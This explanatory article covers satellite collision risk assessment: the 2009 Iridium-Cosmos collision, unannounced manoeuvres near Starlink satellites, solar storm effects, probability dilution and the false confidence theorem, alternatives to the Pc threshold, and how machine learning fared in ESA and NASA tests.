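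### Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251

The 2009 collision had a different cause, because screening did find the pair. At 16:56 UTC on 10 February, Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 hit each other 789 km above northern Siberia, at a relative speed of 11.7 km per second. Iridium 33 was a working 560 kg communications satellite. Cosmos 2251, a 950 kg Russian military satellite, had been out of service since 1995 and had no propulsion, so only Iridium 33 could have moved to avoid the collision.

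The website CelesTrak had calculated that the satellites would miss each other by 584 m. Its screening service, SOCRATES, uses orbital elements, short descriptions of each orbit that the US military publishes. Srinivas and colleagues point out that for most objects the public catalogue gives no covariance, a measure of the uncertainty in an object's position, so a reader of such a forecast can't tell how far to trust the predicted distance. The two orbits crossed at roughly a right angle, and if either satellite reached the crossing a little over a tenth of a second early or late, that alone could turn the predicted miss into a collision.

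Iridium had little reason to single out this pass. At a forum in June 2007, John Campbell of Iridium had said the company was receiving about 400 notices a week of objects due to pass within 5 km of one of its satellites. He estimated the risk of collision at one in 50 million per pass. At those rates, Iridium could expect one collision across its constellation in about 2,400 years.

Campbell's estimate was probably too low. If passes are spread evenly over a circle 5 km in radius, and the two objects have a combined radius of 5 m, one pass in a million ends in a collision. At 400 passes a week, that means one collision in about 48 years. Many of the objects were small fragments, so the true figure was probably between this estimate and Campbell's. Iridium could not have moved a satellite for each of 20,000 notices a year, and nothing in the public data distinguished this one from the rest.

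Even a probability of collision (Pc) based on the same forecast would not have helped. With a combined radius of 5 m and a predicted miss of 584 m, the simple formula from the first section gives a Pc below 1 in 37,000, whatever uncertainty is assumed. An operator using today's common threshold of 1 in 10,000 would not have moved the satellite.

The US military had more accurate orbital data than it published, but in 2009 it routinely screened only a limited set of satellites for close approaches. After the collision it extended the screening, and it now warns all satellite operators, including those in Russia and China, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York. Operators are still free to ignore the warnings, and no organisation has the job of deciding which of two satellites should move.

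The public data did not show which pass was dangerous, so better ranking software would not have prevented the collision. Iridium would have had a chance to act if someone with more accurate orbits for both satellites had been responsible for comparing them and calling the company. Even then, the better data might have produced a Pc too low to prompt a manoeuvre.

By January 2016, trackers had catalogued nearly 2,300 fragments from the two satellites. One fragment passed about 120 m from the International Space Station in March 2012, while the crew of six sheltered in the docked Soyuz capsules.

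### Manoeuvres that nobody announced

Software can forecast the orbit of debris, within limits, but a working satellite can fire its thrusters at any time. If its operator does not share a planned maneuver, everyone else's warnings are based on a path the satellite is about to leave.

SpaceX's *Stargaze* describes a case from late 2025 in which a Starlink satellite was due to pass another company's satellite at about 9,000 m. Five hours before closest approach, the other satellite manoeuvred and the predicted distance fell to about 60 m. SpaceX's tracking system detected the change and issued new CDMs, and the Starlink satellite planned an avoidance manoeuvre within an hour. Tesla Mag's *SpaceX : deux satellites à 134 mètres, les opérateurs mis en cause* appears to describe the same event, which it dates to 1 October 2025. It gives a predicted miss distance of 57 m before the Starlink satellite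 moved and about 1 km afterwards.

In August 2026 the satellite STARLINK-2140 had much less time, because an updated warning, again after an unannounced manoeuvre, arrived only 30 minutes before closest approach. That was too late for it to use its engines, so it turned edge-on to present the smallest possible area, and the two satellites passed 134 m apart. In both cases, the earlier forecasts may have been accurate for the path the other satellite was then following, but they became useless when it fired its thrusters.

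Over six months, SpaceX counted about 164,000 conjunctions, or some 900 a day, in which the closest approach came within four hours of an unannounced manoeuvre by the other satellite. The company says not all of them were dangerous. But if the manoeuvre had created a risk, the Starlink satellite would have lacked the information to avoid the other one.

After the December 2025 pass, Nicolls blamed operators' failure to coordinate for most of the danger that satellites face, Thubron reports. TecnoAndroid's *SpaceX chiede agli operatori di condividere i dati dei satelliti* reports that at the International Astronautical Congress in October 2026, he compared well-tracked debris to obstacles on a road, which a driver can measure, predict and avoid, and said that the real trouble was operators who manoeuvre without warning. SpaceX's report to the FCC says only that the inconsistent supply of good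 ephemerides from other operators "increases overall collision risk", without ranking that risk against others.

Nicolls and NASA could both be right, because Nicolls was talking about objects that an operator could hope to avoid, while NASA's finding about millimetre-sized debris concerned what is most likely to puncture a spacecraft. SpaceX has an interest in the matter because it operates about two-thirds of the active satellites in low orbit. It suffers more than anyone from other operators' silence, but its fleet is also a large part of the traffic they have to avoid. China complained to the United Nations in 2021 about Starlink satellites passing close to its space station.

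SpaceX's count of its own avoidance manoeuvres does not measure how much of the collision risk comes from operators not sharing their manoeuvre plans. Its satellites made 207,152 such manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026. The ten objects that caused the most were all other operators' satellites, led by the Chinese satellite Tiantie Keji with 1,809, but these ten account for less than 7% of the total. SpaceX's action threshold is also so low that most of the manoeuvres responded to risks that other operators would have accepted. A satellite can rank high because its orbit often crosses Starlink's, even if its operator shares every plan.

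According to UA.News' *SpaceX calls for data sharing after dangerous Starlink close approaches*, Nicolls showed a chart in which the satellites without shared ephemerides were mostly Chinese or Russian, though some operators in the United States, Europe and Japan also did not share theirs. Tesla Mag reports that, according to SpaceX, some operators want to protect commercial information and others would like to share but cannot get their government's permission. No treaty requires operators to share ephemerides.

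Countries with poor relations can still share enough information to avoid a collision. *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle* (Sayers, 2026) reports that China and NASA did so for the first time in October 2025, although neither gave the other more than it had to.

An uploaded ephemeris can also be late or wrong. SpaceX told the FCC that some operators stop uploading for long periods, or share a file only after radar data show a high-risk conjunction. Some files describe impossible paths, such as a trajectory that falls back to Earth for a satellite in a stable circular orbit. Others differ greatly from the satellite's actual path because its thrusters are unreliable or its operator planned the burn badly. SpaceX's own examples of bad files suggest that sharing plans in advance would not remove the risk completely, although Digi24's *SpaceX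 critică operatorii care lansează sateliți, dar nu le dezvăluie traiectoria* cites the company's claim that it would.

Better software and sensors can help more with unannounced manoeuvres than with untracked debris. Stargaze, SpaceX's tracking system, uses the star trackers on Starlink satellites, which are small cameras that normally help determine which way a satellite is pointing. Nicolls estimates that the system detects about 90% of the manoeuvring satellites that cross Starlink's orbits, but nobody independent appears to have checked this figure. Software can also test uploaded files for errors. SpaceX's sharing platform automatically analyses how accurate each operator's predictions are, according to *100 000 Starlink и 1 млн Starmind AI*.

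A tracking system can detect a burn only after it has begun. In October 2025, detection left more than four hours before closest approach, enough for the Starlink satellite to move. A satellite that manoeuvres ten minutes before a crossing would leave almost no time to react, however good the software. Its operator may have known about the burn for days, so announcing it would have solved the problem much earlier.

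### When the atmosphere changes

Solar storms can make a forecast wrong without anyone firing a thruster. They heat and expand the upper atmosphere, so satellites in low orbit meet denser air. The extra drag lowers a satellite's orbit, and because lower orbits take less time, the satellite runs ahead of its predicted position.

A storm can shift a satellite several kilometres along its orbit in a day. Suppose drag normally slows a satellite by 0.6 millionths of a metre per second every second, a plausible value at about 500 km, and a storm doubles it for a day. The shift along the orbit is 1.5 times the extra deceleration times the square of the time: 1.5 × 0.0000006 × 86,400², or about 6.7 km. Drag affects a light, flat fragment more than a dense satellite, so the storm moves the two objects in a conjunction by different amounts. This can bring together objects that would have missed each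 other, or separate objects that were due to pass dangerously close.

Mashiku and colleagues followed three satellites through a week that included a solar disturbance on the fifth day. Satellite A is the one from the first section whose early warning was withdrawn because of better tracking.

| Satellite | Before the disturbance | After it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Warned on day 1 of a high-risk pass on day 5; cleared around day 4 | Conjunction with the same object reappeared on day 6, then resolved without a manoeuvre |
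| B | Warned on day 2; the risk seemed to have gone by day 3 | Conjunction returned with one day left before closest approach on day 7 |
| C | Made a routine manoeuvre on day 3; had a minor conjunction on day 4, which resolved by day 5 | High-risk conjunction appeared with only several hours left |

The operator of Satellite B had good reason to stop preparing on day 3. When the conjunction reappeared, the operator had one day to assess it, plan a burn and send the commands, whereas the European Space Agency plans possible manoeuvres at least two days ahead. Satellite C's operator had only hours. A withdrawn warning therefore means that the pass looks safe under the forecast drag, but a storm can change the drag and make the pass dangerous again.

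Faster software would have given these operators some extra time, provided that sensors had tracked the objects again after the disturbance. A better forecast of the storm and its effect on drag would have given them more. A learned model using only messages issued before day 5 would have had no measurement of the storm's effect. Mashiku and colleagues think learned models could help in such cases, but only if someone can quantify the expected disturbance. As a simpler precaution, sorting software could keep a withdrawn conjunction on its list until the objects have passed each other, and check it again whenever solar activity rises.

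### A warning that nobody can use

Sometimes a satellite cannot be protected even when every step up to the decision works. In February 2024, NASA's TIMED satellite, which studies the upper atmosphere, passed close to the defunct Russian satellite Cosmos 2221. The probability of collision (Pc) kept rising until closest approach, but the two satellites missed.

Analysts knew about this pass in advance and rated it as dangerous, so it was not a missed threat. But neither satellite could manoeuvre, and NASA could only wait. Better tracking could have narrowed the range of possible miss distances, and better software could have updated the Pc faster, but neither could have prevented a collision. Protection against a pass like this has to start years earlier, by fitting satellites with thrusters and removing them from orbit before they stop responding to commands.

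## Why can poor data make a dangerous pass look safe?

The probability of collision (Pc) can be low because good tracking rules out a collision or because the tracking is too poor to indicate one, as the earlier table of Pc values showed. Past a certain point, worse data lowers Pc, an effect analysts call probability dilution.

The running example, with a combined radius (R) of 5 m and a predicted miss (D) of 300 m, has both kinds of low value:

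| Uncertainty in each direction (S) | Pc | What the operator knows |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | about 8 in 100 billion | The objects will almost certainly miss |
| 200 m | about 1 in 10,000 | A collision is quite compatible with the data |
| 2,000 m | about 3 in a million | Hardly anything about where the fragment will pass |

An operator with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would leave the satellite alone at both 50 m and 2,000 m. Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events*, compare this to two cars in a large car park. If we know the cars are at opposite ends, they are certainly not side by side. If we know only that both are somewhere in the car park, they are probably not side by side, but only because few pairs of cars are.

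### Where Pc peaks

The formula from the first section multiplies two factors, R²/2S² and exp(−D²/2S²). As S grows, the first factor shrinks, because the same probability covers a larger area. The second factor grows, because a predicted miss of 300 m is weaker evidence of safety when the error may be larger than that.

Substituting q = 1/(2S²) into the formula gives Pc = R²q · exp(−D²q). Its slope with respect to q is R² · exp(−D²q) · (1 − D²q), which is zero at the peak, where q = 1/D² and therefore S = D/√2. In the example, the peak is at S = 212 m, where Pc is about 1 in 9,800. Analysts call the range of S above the peak the dilution region.

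If the uncertainty is circular, the collision probability (Pc) peaks at R²/(2.718 × D²), where R is the combined radius of the two objects and D is the predicted miss distance. With R = 5 m, Pc stays below 1 in 10,000 for any predicted miss of more than about 303 m, however good or bad the tracking is.

### How often Pc would catch a real collision

Suppose the two objects are heading for a direct hit, so the true miss distance is zero. The forecast will still show a miss, because tracking errors shift the estimated position. With S = 200 m, the chance that the forecast shows a miss of 300 m or more is exp(−1.125), or 32%. The forecast in the running example would therefore not be unusual for two objects about to collide.

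Elkantassi and Davison warned in *Space Oddity?* (2021) that the usual estimate of the probability of collision (Pc) can be badly biased. Carpenter and colleagues explain that it tends to be too low because errors make the predicted miss distance longer than the true one on average, which puts the centre of the uncertainty too far from the satellite.

Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, calculated how often an operator would detect a direct hit using a collision probability threshold of 4.4 in 10,000, the level at which NASA then classed a conjunction as high risk. The operator would detect 91.2% of such collisions if the position uncertainty was 10 times the combined radius of the two objects, 64.8% if it was 20 times, and none if it was more than 33.74 times. For a combined radius of 5 m, no collision could trigger the alarm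 until the uncertainty fell below about 170 m.

Setting D to zero confirms the last figure. The second factor in the formula becomes 1, which leaves Pc = R²/(2S²). This equals 0.00044 when S/R is 33.71, and the difference from 33.74 may be due to rounding. If the uncertainty is any larger, even a forecast of a dead-centre hit gives a probability below the threshold.

The other two figures follow from the same formula. For a direct hit, the factor exp(−D²/2S²) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Pc reaches a threshold T only if this factor is at least 2T(S/R)², so the chance of detection is 1 − 2T(S/R)². With T = 0.00044 and S/R = 10, that gives 1 − 0.088, or 91.2%. The formula can also be applied to other thresholds, here with R = 5 m:

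| S | Detected at 4.4 in 10,000 | Detected at 1 in 10,000 | Detected at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 91.2% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 100 m | 64.8% | 92% | 99.2% |
| 200 m | 0 | 68% | 96.8% |
| 400 m | 0 | 0 | 87.2% |
| 1,000 m | 0 | 0 | 20% |

Carpenter and colleagues got a matching result by simulating 10,000 forecasts of a direct hit between two objects with a combined radius of 10 m and an uncertainty of 100 m. In 2% of the forecasts, Pc was below 1 in 10,000. An operator who took that threshold to mean a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly dismissing a collision would underestimate that chance by a factor of 200.

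### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues trace the problem to probability itself. Dilution would make sense, they argue, if the satellite's path were really random. If two satellites were certain to collide, and one was tumbling with a thruster its operator could barely control, a random push from that thruster would probably prevent the collision, and a stronger push would do so more reliably. But recalculating the same orbits from worse data doesn't move either satellite, so it can't make a collision less likely.

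The false confidence theorem applies when an analyst uses data to calculate an ordinary continuous probability distribution for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the true miss distance. It states that for any level of belief and any frequency below 100%, there is at least one false statement about the quantity to which the analyst's method will assign at least that much belief at least that often. For example, the method will assign at least 99.9% belief to one particular false statement at least 99.9% of the time.

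A small enough region around the true value holds almost none of the probability, because the distribution has no infinitely high peak. The statement "the true value lies outside this region" therefore receives nearly all the probability, even though it is false. This is true however much data there is, because the region can always be made smaller.

The theorem matters in practice only if people ask about such a tiny region. In most fields nobody would, but operators assessing conjunctions do, because the hard-body circle is usually tiny compared with the uncertainty. With R = 5 m and S = 200 m, every possible forecast gives at least 99.97% confidence that the objects will miss, even when they are about to collide.

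Balch and colleagues attribute the problem to the rule that the probabilities of "collision" and "no collision" must add up to 1, which makes poor evidence for a collision count as strong evidence of safety. Martin (2019), in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference*, argues for degrees of belief that need not add up to 1, so that both statements can receive little belief when the data are poor. He also proposes that these degrees of belief can be trusted only if a false statement receives 99% belief at most 1% of the time, 90% belief at most 10% of the time, and so on for every level.

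### Moving whenever the ellipsoids overlap

Balch and colleagues' remedy meets that condition. The operator draws an ellipsoid around each object's predicted position, large enough to contain the true position at a chosen confidence level, and moves the satellite if the ellipsoids come within the objects' combined radius of each other. If the objects are going to collide and each is inside its ellipsoid, the ellipsoids must come that close, so the operator can miss a collision only when at least one object is outside its ellipsoid.

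Ellipsoids that extend four standard deviations each contain the true position about 99.9% of the time. At least one of the two will miss it in at most 0.227% of cases, so at most that share of real collision courses would go undetected. This figure can't be compared with a Pc threshold of 1 in 10,000, because that threshold doesn't limit the share of collisions missed.

An overlap rule leads to many extra manoeuvres. Hejduk and colleagues studied conjunctions in the dilution region for 12 NASA spacecraft at around 700 km in 2017 and 2018. One day before closest approach, 33 of the conjunctions had a Pc above 1 in 10,000, while 335 broke an overlap rule set at 95% confidence. Changing the confidence to 90% or 99% made little difference.

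In a later study, Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, used NASA's messages from October 2018 to December 2023. They tested a simplified overlap rule at three standard deviations, and also counted critically diluted conjunctions. These are conjunctions whose Pc is below 1 in 10,000 but would exceed it if the uncertainty shrank to its most dangerous size and nothing else changed. The figures below are cases per spacecraft per year, half a day before closest approach:

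| Lowest height of orbit | Pc above 1 in 10,000 | Critically diluted | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600–800 km | 0.95 | 1.13 | 75 |
| 350–500 km | 8.06 | 3.88 | 248 |

An operator in the higher band would go from about one manoeuvre a year to more than one a week. Few missions could sustain that many, and Hejduk and colleagues report that Balch himself doubts the rule would work in operations.

### Keeping Pc but recalibrating it

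An operator could keep Pc and adjust the threshold to the quality of the data. Balch and colleagues accept that Pc could serve as a test statistic, a number compared with a threshold chosen to give a known error rate, but every conjunction would need its own threshold. In the running example, by the detection formula, an operator who wanted to miss only 1% of direct hits would have to act at a Pc of 1 in 20,000 when S is 50 m, 1 in 320,000 when S is 200 m, and 1 in 32 million when S is 2,000 m.

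The cautious test that Elkantassi and colleagues applied to the NASA data uses the miss distance instead of Pc. It assumes the objects will collide and calculates how often tracking errors would then produce a predicted miss at least as large as the one observed. This frequency is a p-value, and a small one is evidence against a collision. In the simplest version, which assumes a direct hit, the p-value is exp(−D²/2S²). For the running example it is about 1.5 in 100 million at S = 50 m, 32% at 200 m and 99% at 2,000 m. Greater uncertainty never lowers the p-value, so there is no dilution.

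A p-value of 99% means that the data do almost nothing to rule out a collision, not that a collision is 99% likely. Elkantassi and colleagues proved that, in their version of the test, Pc is never larger than the p-value, so the test flags more conjunctions than Pc does at the same cut-off. Fewer than 3% of the NASA conjunctions it flagged at its strict setting, a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, had a Pc that high. Carpenter and colleagues suggest a cut-off of around 1%, which they consider closer to what operators intend with today's Pc threshold.

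Carpenter and colleagues also compared how well the two measures separate collisions from misses. They took 19,317 real encounters and altered each to create one artificial hit and one artificial miss. Both measures did well when the misses were far from the satellite, but when the misses were close, the p-value detected more hits for the same rate of false alarms. The researchers caution that the result may not hold in real operations.

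For circular uncertainty, these remedies are nearly the same rule. Whether operators use an adjusted Pc threshold that misses 1% of direct hits, a p-value cut-off of 1% or a three-standard-deviation overlap rule, they move the satellite when the predicted miss distance is less than about three times the uncertainty. At S = 2,000 m, that threshold is about 6 km. The extra manoeuvres come from requiring a high detection rate with poor data, so using a different statistic can't remove them.

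Evidence theory is another way to express the same uncertainty. It gives each statement a belief, which measures the evidence for it, and a plausibility, which measures the lack of evidence against it. If the p-value serves as the plausibility, a collision at S = 2,000 m has a plausibility of 99% and a belief of zero, while a safe pass has a belief of only 1%. This describes the operator's ignorance better than a Pc of 3 in a million does, but it doesn't determine whether the operator should move the satellite.

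### Asking for more tracking

Balch and colleagues want operators to act on overlaps, but they say that when several days remain, it is usually sensible to collect more data before deciding. Better tracking either shows that the objects will miss or raises the collision probability (Pc) enough to justify a burn.

Sensors cannot follow every fragment more closely, so someone has to choose which conjunctions get extra tracking. One method is to calculate the maximum Pc, the highest value Pc would reach if the uncertainty shrank and the predicted miss stayed the same. In the running example with S = 2,000 m, the maximum is just above 1 in 10,000, so the conjunction would qualify. Satcat uses this method and suggests requesting extra observations of poorly tracked objects, though it also suggests that a manoeuvre is worthwhile if the maximum exceeds the threshold.

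New tracking can raise Pc above the supposed maximum, because it normally changes the predicted miss distance as well. If the fragment turned out to be on course to pass at 20 m, with S = 200 m, Pc would be about 3 in 10,000, three times that maximum. Still, the method picks out few enough cases to be practical. Hejduk and colleagues feared that doubling the number of actions in the dilution region would become untenable as new radars found more debris. The 2024 study found only one to four critically diluted conjunctions per spacecraft per year, and Hejduk and Snow think operators could probably handle them. Requesting observations for that many would be easier still than moving the spacecraft each time.

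### The case for leaving Pc alone

A Bayesian treats probability as a degree of belief, starting from prior knowledge and updating it with the data. On this view a diluted Pc is correct. Suppose that one of a million conjunctions with S = 2,000 m will end in a collision, roughly the rate for objects entering the screening volume. Pc can't exceed about 3 in a million for any of them, so an operator with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 dismisses them all and misses the collision, though the other 999,999 dismissals are right.

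Balch and colleagues' detection rate and the collision probability (Pc) can both be right, because the detection rate describes that one collision and Pc describes all million passes. A Pc of 3 in a million is also close to the collision rate expected before anyone looked at the data, so the operator has learned almost nothing about this particular pass.

The Bayesian defence depends on the starting assumption. The usual formula in effect treats every position in the conjunction plane, out to infinity, as equally likely beforehand. This is unrealistic, because operators only notice a conjunction when the object enters the screening volume. But when Carpenter and colleagues restricted the assumption to that volume, Pc usually changed very little. Martin, despite his criticism of probabilities, agrees that analysts should use real prior information when they have it, and operators have records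 of many thousands of past conjunctions. A harder problem is that the sum of many Pc values may not match the long-term frequency of collisions, as Morris, Hejduk and Newman warn in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*.

Hejduk and colleagues at NASA have practical reasons for acting on Pc as it stands. They presume a miss unless the data give good evidence of danger, because a manoeuvre has its own risks, such as a stuck thruster. If the data are poor, the burn also has to be large, and the operator can't be sure that it will make things better. The team adds that operators already accept the risk from debris too small to track, which it estimates accounts for about 95% of potential collisions, so a few ambiguous warnings add little to the total risk.

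The argument about small debris is weaker than the others. An operator accepts that risk because it can do nothing about it, but this doesn't justify ignoring a risk it could reduce with another radar observation. The argument is a good reason not to move the satellite at every overlap, since dozens of extra burns a year would remove only a small part of the total danger.

Hejduk and Snow suggest judging each method by its effect on a satellite's lifetime risk. Suppose a satellite has a 4 in 10,000 chance of being hit by a trackable object during its life, and a method would detect 90% of those collisions. Acting on its warnings would reduce the risk to 4 in 100,000. An operator could then weigh that reduction against the number of manoeuvres the method requires. For now, the major centres have kept the probability of collision (Pc). Hejduk and Snow list NASA, EU SST and the French and Japanese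 space agencies among those that compare it with a threshold.

### When the stated uncertainty is wrong

All these methods require covariance realism, meaning that the stated uncertainty matches the actual errors. Analysts can check this by comparing old predictions with more accurate positions calculated later. If the covariances are realistic and the errors normally distributed, about 39% of errors in the conjunction plane should fall within one standard deviation, 86% within two and 99% within three.

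The most dangerous mismatch is a covariance that understates the true uncertainty. If the true uncertainty in the running example is 200 m but the message gives 50 m, the operator sees a Pc of 8 in 100 billion instead of 1 in 10,000. An overlap rule or a p-value wouldn't help, because both would use the same 50 m. Hejduk and Snow list several problems that the covariance may not fully reflect, including questionable tracking and errors in forecasting space weather.

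An overstated covariance can cause a false alarm, but in the dilution region it lowers Pc. A provider that overstates the uncertainty to be cautious may therefore hide a real danger.

Pc also depends on the direction of the uncertainty. Several days before a pass, the ellipse is often long and thin. Suppose it has standard deviations of 2,000 m and 20 m, and the satellite lies 300 m from its centre along the long axis. Pc is then about 1 in 3,300. Turning the ellipse by only 10 degrees lowers Pc to about 1 in 90,000. Carpenter and colleagues found that p-values are about as sensitive to such rotations as Pc is.

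### Slow encounters

The two-dimensional formula requires a straight relative path, a single close approach, a covariance that stays constant during the pass and a negligible error in relative velocity. These conditions hold for most conjunctions outside geosynchronous orbit, according to Hejduk and colleagues, but they can all fail in a slow encounter.

At a relative speed of 10 cm per second, an object takes more than an hour to cross 400 m. In that time, a satellite in low Earth orbit completes about two-thirds of an orbit. Gravity bends the relative path along the way, and the objects may approach each other more than once. The formula counts only one approach, so it can leave out much of the risk.

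Small velocity errors also matter more in slow encounters. An error of 1 cm per second has no noticeable effect on the direction of a 10 km per second encounter, but it can turn the path of a 10 cm per second encounter by almost six degrees. Elkantassi and colleagues describe a version of their test that includes velocity errors, but it still requires a straight path. If the path is curved, analysts can simulate the whole encounter with the Monte Carlo method, provided the covariances are realistic.

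### What a learned model inherits

A model trained to forecast the final Pc will reproduce these weaknesses even if its forecasts are perfect. If sensors rarely detect a fragment and S is still 2,000 m in the last message, the final Pc can't exceed about 3 in a million for a combined radius of 5 m. The conjunction will therefore count as safe in the training data, whether the true miss distance was 5 km or 50 m. Because poor tracking often leads to a low final Pc, the model may rank poorly tracked objects near the bottom of an analyst's list. If operators then requested extra tracking only for conjunctions near the top, the poorly tracked objects would stay that way.

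Recall measured against final Pc can be high even when a model would miss many collisions. For example, a model might flag 95% of the conjunctions whose final Pc is at least 1 in 10,000. At S = 200 m and R = 5 m, only 68% of direct hits would reach that Pc, so the model would flag about 65% of them, assuming that the two kinds of miss are independent. Training on more messages of the same kind would not correct this, because the records contain practically no collisions.

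Designers can avoid part of the problem by having the model forecast more than one quantity, such as the miss distance and its uncertainty separately. Elkantassi and colleagues mention a system by Luis Sánchez Fernández-Mellado and Massimiliano Vasile that combines machine learning with evidence theory and classifies conjunctions by Pc, uncertainty and the cost of a manoeuvre. Simulations suggest that it gives detailed risk assessments, but its routine use is still under evaluation. Such a system could put a poorly tracked fragment in a separate class instead of labelling it safe. It would still depend on the covariances in the messages, so a fragment whose stated uncertainty was far too small would look well tracked.

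## Can machine learning tell which warnings are real?

Machine learning models can help sort collision warnings, but in the most thorough public test they did barely better than assuming that the latest probability of collision (Pc) would not change. Because the records contain practically no collisions, researchers usually try to predict whether Pc will still be high in a later message. A reliable prediction two days ahead would let an operator stop planning a burn if a high Pc was going to fall, or start planning earlier if a low Pc was going to rise.

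### ESA's competition

ESA's 2019 competition ran for two months. The 96 teams had to use messages issued at least two days before closest approach to forecast the collision probability in the final message, issued less than a day before closest approach.

Only 30 of the 15,321 events in the data had a final Pc of at least 1 in 10,000, too few to train and test a model. The organisers therefore counted an event as high-risk if its final Pc was at least 1 in a million, which gave them 515 such events.

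They scored each team by dividing its forecasting error by a measure of how well it separated high-risk from low-risk events. The error was the mean squared error for the high-risk events, in powers of ten. For example, a forecast of 1 in 100,000 for an event that ended at 1 in 10,000 was off by one power of ten. The measure of separation, F2, combines precision (p) and recall (r):

F2 = 5pr / (4p + r)

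F2 runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to recall than to precision. A model with 80% recall and 50% precision gets 0.71, while one with 50% recall and 80% precision gets 0.54. Uriot and colleagues chose it to penalise missed threats more heavily than false alarms. A good forecaster has a small error and a high F2, so a lower overall score is better.

| Forecast | Overall score | Squared error | F2 |
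|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the latest Pc | 0.694 | 0.513 | 0.739 |
| First place | 0.556 | 0.407 | 0.733 |
| Second place | 0.571 | 0.437 | 0.765 |
| Third place | 0.585 | 0.441 | 0.753 |

Only 12 teams beat the baseline of repeating the latest Pc. The winner was slightly worse than the baseline at separating high-risk from low-risk events, but its squared error was low enough to make its overall score 20% better. Judging by the square root of this error, the baseline's forecasts for high-risk events were typically off by a factor of about five, and the winner's by a factor of about four. Both figures understate the errors, because the organisers raised every forecast below 1 in a million to just under that value before calculating them, which limits the penalty for a missed event.

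The winning team first tried random forests, which average many decision trees, and other automated methods. These scored between 0.83 and 1.0 on the test data, worse than the baseline of repeating the latest Pc. The team then wrote a short list of rules by hand. Most of the high-risk events the baseline missed had a latest Pc only slightly below 1 in a million, so the team raised borderline forecasts above that threshold. For example, if the latest Pc was between 1 in 20 million and 1 in 2.5 million, the team forecast 1 in 100,000.

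Other rules marked an event as low-risk if the secondary object was a satellite, the primary was listed as smaller than half a metre, or the predicted miss distance was more than 30 km. The team also lowered the highest forecasts, because Pc usually falls, and adjusted some forecasts by hand at the end.

The third-placed team did use a neural network, but only when the latest Pc was below 1 in a million. Otherwise, the team used the latest value as its prediction. It used the network to find events that resembled 23 cases in the training data whose Pc had risen above that threshold late. This gave the team a slightly better F2 than the baseline.

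### Why the winning rules did not carry over

The winning rules suited an unusual test set. Only 216 of the 515 high-risk events had messages at the right times to serve as test cases, and the organisers put 150 of those in the test set. High-risk events therefore made up 7% of the test set, but less than 1% of the comparable events in the training data. Raising borderline forecasts catches more high-risk events but also causes more false alarms, a trade-off that is much better when 7% of events are high-risk than when 1% are.

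The winner's rules scored 1.08 on the training data and the baseline scored 0.80. The order was reversed on the test data. Uriot and colleagues later compared the two methods on 505 random splits of the eligible events, keeping the share of high-risk events at its natural 2%. The baseline's average F2 was 0.600 and the winner's was 0.516, which is 14% worse.

Teams could also learn about the test set by submitting different forecasts and watching how their scores changed. The organisers had hoped a large number of high-risk test events would make this harder. But in a survey of 22 teams, 30%, including the winner, said they had used trial and error to identify high-risk events.

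The same 505 splits provide the best evidence in favour of learned models. Uriot and colleagues trained models with LightGBM, a program that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The models' average F2 was 0.607, 1.3% better than the baseline. Uriot and colleagues consider this the first demonstration that machine learning is useful for the problem, and argue that even a 1% gain could be transformative when satellites are worth millions. They deliberately kept the models simple and expect that more work on the data would improve them.

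The gain is small in practical terms. If it came entirely from better recall, it would amount to catching roughly two or three more of the 216 high-risk events. The difference was highly significant in a statistical test, but all 505 splits reused the same 216 events, so the test probably overstates the certainty of the result.

The ten best teams all missed the same 11 of the 150 high-risk test events, and all wrongly flagged the same 62 low-risk ones. In these cases, Pc jumped from very low to very high, or the reverse, after the two-day cut-off. The earlier messages showed no trend that could have been used to predict the jump, though they did report unusually large uncertainties. Uriot and colleagues suspect that the latest message contains nearly all the information in the series about the next one, as in some financial data. If so, a more elaborate model of the earlier messages would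 add little.

### NASA's tests

NASA's study, published in 2025, tried a wider range of methods on about 450,000 past conjunction cases and on simulated ones. Mashiku and colleagues report these results:

| Method | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| K-means clustering | Sort cases into two natural groups, using one quantity at a time | 77% correct with Pc, 64% with miss distance |
| Support vector machine | Find the best boundary between safe and unsafe cases | 99.95% correct with Pc, 83% with miss distance |
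| Fuzzy inference | Combine if-then rules in which a value can be partly "low" and partly "high" | Too unreliable for decisions |
| Deep neural network | Estimate risk from several quantities in 1,000 simulated cases | Correlation of about 0.96 with the reference answers |
| Long short-term memory (LSTM) network | Forecast the final miss distance from a series of real messages | Average error 211 m, maximum 2,480 m |

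The 99.95% result mainly shows that two ways of calculating collision risk agree, because the researchers took the correct answers from Monte Carlo simulations. Adding layers to the deep networks did not reliably help. The best network combined the collision probability (Pc) with the angle between the orbits and the Mahalanobis distance, which is the predicted miss measured in standard deviations. Networks that used only Pc did worse.

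A simpler neural network, trained on real messages, detected every event with a Pc above 1 in 100 million and was 94.4% accurate overall. But Mashiku and colleagues describe the improvement over an ordinary Pc threshold as "extremely marginal".

The LSTM network had the harder task of forecasting how an event would develop. It carries information forward from earlier messages, so it can follow changes over time. The team trained it on the 782 events with a predicted miss of under 5 km, only 27 of which were high-risk. Its forecasts came an average of 1.8 days before TCA.

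An average error of 211 m is small for an orbit forecast, but it is 42 times the combined radius of 5 m in the running example. If the network forecasts a miss of 4 km, an error of 211 m makes no difference. If it forecasts a miss of 300 m, the same error leaves the operator unable to tell a near miss from a hit. If an error can reach 2,480 m, even a forecast of a 2 km miss does not rule out a collision.

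The network was accurate to within about 200 m when the predicted miss distance had stayed steady from message to message, but did worse when it had fluctuated, which is when analysts need the most help. The study also does not report how accurate it would be to repeat the latest predicted miss distance, so it is unclear how much the network improved on that.

### Why NASA would not automate the decision

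Mashiku and colleagues conclude that fully automated machine-learning systems are not yet viable for assessing collision risk in operations, partly because data is scarce. Each attempt to fix a weakness in the models left fewer suitable events, so the most sophisticated models had the least data even though they needed the most.

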